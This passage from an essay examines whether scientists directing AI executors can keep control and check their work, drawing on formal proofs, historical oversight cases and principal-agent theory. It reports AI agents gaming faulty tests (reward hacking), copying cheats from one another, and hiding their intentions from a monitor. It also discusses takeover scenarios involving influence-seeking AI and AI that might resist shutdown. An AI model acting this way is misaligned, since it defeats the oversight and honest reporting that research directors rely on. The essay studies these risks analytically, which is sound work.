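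He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. The models caught many of one another's errors, but in a few cases all three missed the same terms. If three checkers each independently miss one error in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. A second AI is a less independent check than a second laboratory because AI models often learn from similar data, so they probably tend to miss the same errors, and because agents can pick up cheating from one another.

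Schwartz estimates that the paper would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. Even if he spent the whole two weeks checking, that was about 10 to 15 percent of the time he would have needed alone. This is good evidence that a director can save a lot of time and still check the result. But Schwartz has written a textbook on the subject, and he concluded that his expertise was essential for judging Claude's accuracy. A director without that expertise would not have known which checks to request, and might well have published the first smooth graph. Newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining ones could be just as hard to spot.

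### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a director can sometimes be sure that a result is correct without following the argument. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She defines an even number as twice some whole number, then writes the proof, which is that if a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2(k + m). A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the definitions, the axioms or theorems that Lean has already checked.

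A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules to a proof by a professor, a student or an AI, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. If the kernel has no relevant bug and the axioms are sound, the theorem is true exactly as written. The computer checks each step, so the director gets the reliability of a step-by-step check with very little effort.

She still has to check that the formal statement matches what she meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. A formal version might be that for every number n there is a prime p, larger than n, such that p + 2 is also prime. If whoever writes it leaves out "larger than n", then p = 3 works for every n, since 3 and 5 are both prime. Lean would accept that one-line proof, which would be correct but would prove only a trivial statement.

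Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Lean for a much harder problem. On November 20, 2026, he announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he released about 17 million lines of code and no paper to explain them. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to finish. Yet the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main library of mathematics, endorsed the proof the next day.

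Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts also had to confirm that the theorem in the code really was the Riemann hypothesis. This check is far easier than reading the proof. The hypothesis says that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, have real part ½. A mathematician can compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with a textbook. Faisal (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* that the two organisations certified both the statement and the proof. Thousands of mathematicians who could never have found the proof now have excellent reason to believe it.

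Little is known yet about why the proof works. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on November 25 that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news's summary of his account, Alpöge began with a simpler setting and steered the search toward one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. A good account of those two ideas could be more useful than the code to a mathematician deciding what to work on next, because it might show which other problems the ideas would solve.

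### Authors who have to explain their work

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to require such explanations. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, asks for a video of 20 to 30 minutes with every paper submitted to its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear on screen and explain the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk.

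STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the organisers' reasons. AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, its area or why anyone wanted it solved. Someone who wrote such a paper probably could not explain it well or say what to study next, and a conference is of little use if speakers can't answer basic questions about their own work. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires every listed author to be human and take responsibility for the paper, and asks authors to disclose any substantial use of AI.

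The organisers were also worried about the number of submissions. The previous two conferences had each received about 800 papers, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, even with a limit of five per author. STOC's public list has 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members. If one member watched each video, and the average video lasted 25 minutes, each member would spend about seven hours watching. Checking the proofs would take far longer. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

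A recorded talk is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote and nobody can interrupt with a question. A live interview would be harder to fake but would take more of the reviewers' time. A good talk also doesn't make a proof correct, so reviewers still judge mainly the written paper. If STOC had cared only about correctness, it could have asked for proofs in Lean. Its rule is more useful for finding out whether a human author knows what the result is for.

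### What checking costs in mathematics, software and biology

The cost of checking differs enormously between fields, and so does what a successful check proves.

| Field | A practical check | Main cost to the director | What success proves | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with formal proofs | Run the proof checker | Computing time; expert reading of the statement | The statement follows from the definitions and axioms | Whether it says what they meant, and why it matters |
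| Software | Run tests | Writing good tests | The program works in the cases tested | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| Laboratory biology | Repeat the experiment or test a consequence | Weeks or months of work, animals, materials | The result probably holds under similar conditions | Whether something else explains it |

Software tests are easy to repeat after every change, but they rarely cover every case. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers as input has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. A formal proof can cover every case if someone can state exactly what the program should do. For many programs nobody can, because some requirements, such as being easy to use, have no formal definition.

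In biology, even repeating the whole experiment may settle little. Goodstein gives the example of two nearly identical genetically modified mice exposed to the same carcinogen. Nobody expects them to develop the same tumour in the same place at the same time. He had long believed that this variation was why scientists faked data in biology and not in physics, since biologists did not have to fear that someone would quickly expose them by repeating the experiment. Schön worked in a part of physics where samples varied almost as much as they do in biology.

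Suppose the kidney PI is 90 percent confident in a result, and a repeat study would confirm a true effect 80 percent of the time and a false one 5 percent of the time. If the repeat fails, the probability that the effect is real is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.65

After another fourteen months and a new colony of mice, she would still think the effect was more likely real than not. A successful repeat would make her more than 99 percent confident that the effect was real, but she would not know what caused it.

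A PI can sometimes avoid this burden by asking for something she can test directly. When the Virtual Lab proposed 92 nanobodies, people could make them and see which ones bound to the virus, without knowing how to design one. Blalock could judge Thomas's operation by whether the dogs lived. A PI can also include a few tubes whose gene activity she already knows among those she sends to the sequencing facility. If the facility gets those right without knowing which they are, she has reason to trust the other results, even though she could not have run the machines herself.

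A less capable director can therefore judge work if she can say exactly what she wants and a machine can check it, or if failure would show up quickly in a test she understands. Formal mathematics and some kinds of software meet the first condition. Engineering a molecule that binds to a virus meets the second. Explaining why something happens often meets neither, because the director has to think of the other possible explanations before she can test them. If an AI had told the kidney PI that her protein causes scarring, the slides could have been genuine and the statistics and code correct. A second laboratory could have repeated the study and also found less scarring. To find the flaw, she would have had to know that low blood pressure protects kidneys and ask whether anyone had measured blood pressure.

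## What changes when executors are more capable than their directors?

Directors often employ people who know far more than they do, and many of these directors stay in charge. Vivien Thomas was a better operator than Alfred Blalock in the dog laboratory, but Blalock chose what they worked on. The sixth premise of the laboratory argument is that directors can also stay in charge of AI executors that are better than the PI at everything, including choosing questions. The best human evidence for this premise comes from patients who hire surgeons, boards that hire chief executives, and the general who ran the atomic bomb project.

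### Patients, boards and General Groves

A patient can't perform her own operation and usually can't tell how well the surgeon performed it, but she still decides whether to have it. If he is careless, she can sue him and regulators can take away his licence. She can ask another surgeon for a second opinion. Nurses and an anaesthetist watch him work. Professional norms require him to explain the risks and to refuse an operation she doesn't need.

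Most of this protection comes from other experts, so it fails when they keep quiet or nobody listens to them. The English breast surgeon Ian Paterson harmed hundreds of patients with unnecessary or badly chosen operations. His patients had little chance of discovering the problem themselves. Colleagues raised concerns in 2003, but his hospital trust did not suspend him until 2011, and a court convicted him in 2017.

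A PI can get a second opinion on an AI's work from another company's model within minutes. She can't sue the model, but she may be able to sue the company that sells it. AI may also be worse than a good surgeon at refusing requests, so it might run a pointless experiment because a PI ordered it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that AI agents tend to follow instructions and please whoever gives them, which may make them less likely to challenge or reject a request.

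A company's board usually knows less about the business than the chief executive and relies on the executive for much of its information. Boards tie the executive's pay to the share price, hire outside auditors and keep the power to dismiss the executive. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) sorts such safeguards into incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and argues that none of them transfers easily to AI. A bonus doesn't motivate a system that doesn't want money. Designers could make it want money, but then it would have a reason to put its own interests ahead of the user's, which is the problem bonuses are meant to solve. Kolt also cites legal scholars who see something circular in having people monitor systems designed to outperform them.

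Dismissal is the board's most powerful safeguard, but it depends on other people's cooperation. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to do this throughout, but nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. At present, a laboratory can replace an AI model more easily than a board can replace a chief executive, because it can rent another model the same day. That would change if the laboratory's working knowledge existed only in a form that one AI system could use, or if a system could resist being shut down.

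Of the three cases, General Leslie Groves's is the closest to research. He commanded the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. He was an army engineer who had supervised the construction of the Pentagon, according to *Leslie R. Groves*, a profile from the US Department of Energy's OSTI. He directed some of the world's best physicists, though he could not do their work himself.

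Groves and Conant (1943) described the formal arrangement in a letter to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the Los Alamos laboratory. A Military Policy Committee set the goals, and Oppenheimer was responsible for the scientific work needed to reach them as early as possible. The committee had some scientific expertise, since its chairman, Vannevar Bush, was an engineer, and James Conant, a chemist, attended all its meetings.

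Groves also used outside experts to check the experts he had. As Seidel recounts in *Oversight committee formed as Lab begins research*, Conant persuaded Groves to appoint a review committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at MIT. In May 1943 the committee endorsed much of the physicists' programme but found that turning the research into a weapon would take far more engineering, which would more than double the laboratory's staff. John Manley, one of the physicists who planned the laboratory, later admitted that the planners had expected to buy a suitable gun from the military.

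The physicists influenced how the laboratory was run and how the bomb was built. Two of the scientists Oppenheimer wanted to recruit thought a military environment was bad for research, and according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves and Conant promised to keep the laboratory civilian through 1943. The army never took it over. Another physicist, Seth Neddermeyer, began experiments on implosion without official recognition from the laboratory. The plutonium bomb later depended on this method, which uses explosives to squeeze the bomb's core. But the physicists did not control what the bomb was for. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves recalled Conant warning him that the physicist Leo Szilard wanted scientists to run the whole project. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan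 without first offering terms of surrender, but it did not change the decision.

Several things helped Groves keep control. Most of the physicists wanted to build the bomb before Germany did, so their goals largely matched his for most of the war. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) points out that their work was also only one of many critical components. They couldn't make a bomb without uranium and plutonium from enormous factories that Groves controlled. Success was also easy to check, because everyone could see whether a test bomb exploded.

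An AI laboratory could copy much of how Groves managed the Manhattan Project's physicists. It can control its agents' access to money, materials and computers, hire outside reviewers, and ask for products that it can test. But physics was the only subject Groves knew less about than the physicists. He was probably better than most of them at running factories, negotiating with politicians and judging people, and he used those skills to direct them. A PI whose AI was better at everything would have no such advantage, and her reviewers might not either.

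### Weber on rulers and officials

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber compares a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert, whether the master is a monarch, a parliament or the voters. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Officials also protect their advantage through secrecy. When a parliament tries to gather its own information, they resist, because a badly informed parliament can't control them.

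Frederick had unlimited formal authority and could dismiss any official, but he knew little about what happened to his orders, and most of what he knew came from the officials themselves. A PI who relies on AI summaries of AI work would have the same difficulty. Weber thought a constitutional king could often have more influence than an absolute one, because public criticism gave the constitutional king information that his officials did not control. This is a good reason to let outsiders inspect an AI laboratory.

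However, Weber thought expert officials sometimes lose to the rulers they serve. He pointed out that slaves were indispensable to some economies but had no power in them, so being indispensable does not by itself give officials power. Rulers also learned to put several experts on a council and use each to check the others. A monarch with plenty of ambitious candidates waiting for promotion could easily replace an official who resisted him, though an official rich enough to do without the post might not mind losing it.

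He also noticed that obedient officials are a danger because an invading army can take over a country's civil service by replacing a few people at the top while the rest go on working. Human technicians might refuse to help someone who stole their laboratory or used it to make weapons. AI executors that always obeyed the recognised director would work just as well for anyone who took her place. Reliable obedience therefore protects the PI from her executors but makes it more important to protect her position from other people.

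### The dispute over agency theory

Economists study the relationship between directors and better-informed executors in principal-agent theory, where the director is the principal and the executor, human or AI, is the agent. Suppose the company that makes the kidney mice knows that an order will take three weeks, but the PI doesn't. The company can then charge her for five weeks. The extra payment is an agency rent, which an executor can earn because the director can't see everything the executor knows and does.

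In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how people could gradually lose control to AI. He argued that trial and error can find ways to reduce reported crime, but works badly for the goal that matters, preventing crime, if nobody can measure how much crime there is. An AI that runs a police force might lower the reported figure by discouraging complaints. At first people would notice such failures and improve the measures. Eventually that job would become too hard for them, and they would give it to AI systems with measurable targets of their own. Meanwhile, people might get richer for a long time, and well-informed people would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

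Christiano's second worry was that training might produce systems that try to gain influence. Such a system would score well in training, because a high score is a good way to get influence, and it would be helpful for as long as people could replace it. The breakdown might come during a war or a serious cyberattack, when several systems failed together and people could not recover without them. He thought influence-seeking systems were very plausible by default but said he didn't know how often training would produce them. In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating to 100 billion AI "employees" and then being unable to reverse the decision, partly because nearly everyone doing any work would oppose it. OpenAI's board met similar opposition from the company's staff, on a smaller scale, when it dismissed Altman.

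The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this did not fit the large literature on agency problems. Economists have found many things that make executors harder to direct, including hidden actions, noisy results, executors who are hard to replace and executors who can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter executors are worse, all else equal. Their models usually assume that executors are perfectly rational, and so infinitely smart, and the resulting losses tend to be modest. Hanson doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen would be better off with stupid advisers.

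Hanson thought it plausible that agency losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. Suppose a project is worth 100 and the director loses 10 percent to agency problems, leaving her 90. If better executors raise its value to 1,000 and she still loses 10 percent, she gets 900. She would be worse off than before only if the loss rose above 91 percent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a partly similar conclusion, that a director may do well to delegate to a very capable executor whose aims differ somewhat from hers, since it may find better opportunities than she would. But a more capable executor may also face more dangerous decisions, such as whether to make a virus that a less capable technician couldn't design.

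The example of the child ruler can support either side. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and protector, Richard, took his throne. Stuart Armstrong's reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if…* (2019), used such depositions as an example of a failure that economic models seldom include. A commenter objected that individual cases prove little and that it would be more useful to compare how often advisers depose child and adult rulers. This is a sensible test of whether a gap in ability makes things worse, but the gap between a child ruler and his advisers is much smaller than the gap between a person and a future AI might be.

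Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They asked Christiano whether his scenario needed unusually high agency rents, and he said it did not. AI systems could earn ordinary rents for years, and the harm would come from what they later did with their accumulated influence. A guard who is paid slightly too much earns a small rent. If he spends it on a gun and shoots his employer, agency theory doesn't count her much greater loss as part of the rent.

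Carlier and Davidson also found that principal-agent models rarely describe a director who is less capable than her executor. After an extensive search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the director reasoned less well. Most models also assume that courts will enforce any contract and that the director knows every action the executor could take. The second assumption rules out one of the main dangers, that the executor will do something the director did not foresee. In an example they borrow from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask an AI to make the oceans less acidic, and it does so with a chemical reaction that also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Models that assume the director knows every possible action cannot be used to estimate how likely people are to overlook one like that.

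Hanson answered that real employers overlook things all the time, so if this caused major losses, economists would have had good reason to model it. Carlier and Davidson said that the economists they consulted expected to learn little from such models, because the conclusions follow almost directly from what the models assume the director doesn't know. They still thought agency theory could help estimate how much influence AI systems might accumulate. Competition between AI systems, which are easy to copy, could keep rents low, while more complex tasks and weaker monitoring could raise them.

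Hanson's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the sixth premise needs. It shows that executors' greater intelligence alone need not ruin a director who knows what they can do and can enforce an agreement with them. Christiano describes a plausible way for both conditions to fail but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Carlier and Davidson's review removes a reason for confidence, but it gives no reason to expect disaster, because we can infer very little about what would happen to weaker directors from a lack of models that include them.

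### Speed, number and shared faults

AI differs from technical staff in ways that could matter before it becomes better than people at everything. One difference is that it can work faster and in greater numbers. A PI with more or faster executors can check a smaller share of their work, which weakens the premises that directors keep control as their groups grow and that they can judge the results they receive.

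Copies of one AI model also share its faults. Suppose a laboratory has 100 projects, each done by a different technician who independently has a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding a stain. On average, one project will have the error, and the other technicians may notice it. If 100 copies of one model do the work instead, and the model has a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding the stain, the average is still one faulty project. But there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 are wrong and that no other executor will notice. This mainly weakens the premise that directors can judge the work, because agreement between copies is poor evidence that they are right.

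Faults can also spread from one AI agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write code for specific test cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

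Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33 percent of agents in teams during the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone but had read that sentence, 30 cheated.

When agents saw a cheat in the team's shared record that the system had accepted, 94 percent of them cheated, compared with 4 percent of agents who had seen only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped less than a director might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated anyway. They could see from the record that the method was unacceptable, but also that it worked on the test.

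Vaid then put 256 agents in a network in which each could see the code of six neighbours. One agent always cheated, and the system did not label any code as accepted. Over the next three rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent. Of agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In a team with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning. A director therefore needs to find the first cheat quickly, and probably needs to remove it from the shared record as well as mark it as wrong. Vaid did not test whether removal works.

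People copy one another's bad behaviour too, and Vaid's explanation draws on experiments with people. But a laboratory with one susceptible technician may have ten others who aren't, whereas all copies of a model share its susceptibility, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid also cites other researchers' work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a good result for one version doesn't guarantee that a company's other models will behave as well.

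In the experiments, agents that seldom cheated alone often cheated in groups, which weakens the premise that AI stays within the request. A PI who tested her executors one at a time could badly misjudge how they would behave together. The experiments don't show how often this happens in real laboratories, because they used one kind of task and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

### Goals, liability and hidden steps

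Unlike Jim's researchers, an AI executor has no career that depends on the director's opinion, and its contract is in effect with the company that made it. Its behaviour depends on its training, which the PI usually had no part in and can't inspect. If training went well, having no career at stake could be an advantage, because the executor would have no personal reason to mislead her. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, note that an executor can know more than its director without causing harm if their aims fully match, since it will report honestly. Problems arise when executors acquire aims of their own, and the paper cites evidence that AI agents sometimes do.

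This weakens the premise that AI stays within the request, because directors lose a familiar way to correct an executor whose motives differ from theirs. If a technician cares more about finishing early than about careful scoring, the PI can change his pay or deny him a good reference. If an AI has learned to prefer high test scores to correct answers, she can change her instructions or use another model, but she can't use pay or a reference to encourage honesty. Kolt adds that human executors often cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it through incompetence, and a reward doesn't help an executor that can't do the task. Incompetence should matter less as AI improves, but the problem of motives will remain.

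Technical staff can also lose their jobs, their licences or, in serious cases, their freedom. These risks give them a reason to obey the rules. They also make a surgeon's signed report better evidence, because the surgeon has something to lose if it is false. AI has no money to pay a fine and no obvious reason to fear prison or disgrace. This weakens both the premise that AI stays within the request and the premise that directors can judge its work. The law can punish an AI's maker or user instead, and Kolt mentions an argument that makers may care enough about their reputations to train their systems accordingly. But a company with a million customers has much less at stake in one kidney study than a technician whose name is on it.

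The last difference concerns goals that an AI sets along the way. Suppose the PI asks an AI whether the protein causes scarring. The AI passes part of the job to a second agent and asks for a short summary of the measurements that concern scarring. The second agent leaves out the blood pressure because nobody asked about it. The first agent accurately reports what it received, and the PI never learns that she has a decision to make. Both agents followed their instructions, and neither had a motive to deceive her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that delegation can lose value even without a conflict of interest, because directors can't write down everything they want and never see some of the information their executors use.

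Hidden steps of this kind weaken the first premise as well as the fifth. The PI still appears to hold research agency, but an agent two levels below her has decided what counts as relevant evidence. Human laboratories have hidden steps too, as Neddermeyer's experiments show, but his colleagues knew what he was doing and could argue with him. Kolt describes a common-law rule that might help. An agent can usually appoint another agent only if the principal has agreed, or in an emergency when asking is impossible. A laboratory could require its AI executors to follow the same rule and to send the PI the instructions they give to others, though she would have to find time to read them.

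### Where AI is easier to direct

AI is easier to direct than people in some ways, partly because an AI system can record every command it runs and every file it changes. Jan Hendrik Schön's managers had no such record, and Frederick the Great had no complete account of what his officials did with his decrees. The main weakness is that a log of actions doesn't always explain them. Vaid notes that a model's written reasoning can omit the real causes of what it does, and cites an experiment in which training against a monitor led agents to keep cheating while hiding their intentions.

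A director can also run an AI again from the same starting point. She can't repeat last March with her technician to see whether he would have reported the low blood pressure if she had worded her request differently. With an AI, she could give the same request to 84 copies, change one sentence for another 84 and compare the results. Vaid used this method to find the sentence that led lone agents to cheat. The comparison is less useful if an agent can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

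It is also easy to replace an AI agent with a new one. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent of the time for agents that had not seen one. The rate was 39 percent when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A laboratory could therefore remove most of this habit by replacing its agents between projects, whereas a technician who has learned to cut corners brings the habit to the next project.

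Finally, AI doesn't need to earn credit or protect its reputation, so a PI can more easily ask it to look for mistakes in its own work. This removes a common motive for fraud, but AI can still cheat for other reasons. Vaid's agents, for example, cheated to pass a test.

### Where new directors would come from

All of these safeguards depend on a competent director, and laboratories currently train directors by having junior scientists perform most experiments and later supervise them. When her slides look pale, the kidney PI suspects old stain because she once stained slides herself. If AI takes over the staining, coding and analysis, a PI may have no practical reason to hire students, and they may lose the experience that would have taught them to direct.

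Surgery offers some evidence. In a traditional operation, the surgeon needs a trainee's help for hours. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) reports that when hospitals brought in robots that let one surgeon control all the instruments, trainees spent much more time watching. Many finished their training with little skill on the robot. The minority who became good at it mostly learned unofficially, in ways such as practicing at length on simulators and operating with little supervision.

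Anthropic found a similar effect on a smaller scale in an experiment published in January 2026. Fifty-two mostly junior programmers had to learn an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz soon afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others. Learning less matters for direction as well as execution, since Schwartz knew which checks to ask Claude for from years of doing such calculations himself.

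The opposing view is that directors need to understand the work but don't need to have done all of it. Groves never worked as a physicist, and de Prony's mathematicians had not started out doing the addition. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to program. In the quiz experiment, participants who asked the assistant for explanations instead of finished code did much better than those who let it do the work. A student with AI executors might direct ten small projects during a doctorate instead of carrying out one, and so get more practice than students do now at choosing questions and recognising bad answers.

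This could work if laboratories plan for it. A supervisor could hide a known error in an AI's analysis and see whether the student finds it, or have her do a few experiments by hand before she delegates the rest. Science also trains far more people than it needs as directors. A field with 1,000 PIs who each serve for 25 years needs only 40 new ones a year, so it could train many fewer students without running short of PIs.

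But neither the surgical study nor the quiz measured whether people could direct research a decade later. Nobody has yet trained a generation of scientists who mostly supervise AI, and individual laboratories have little reason to pay for the experiment. A laboratory that stops taking students saves money immediately, while any shortage of competent directors would appear many years later and would also affect laboratories that had kept training people.
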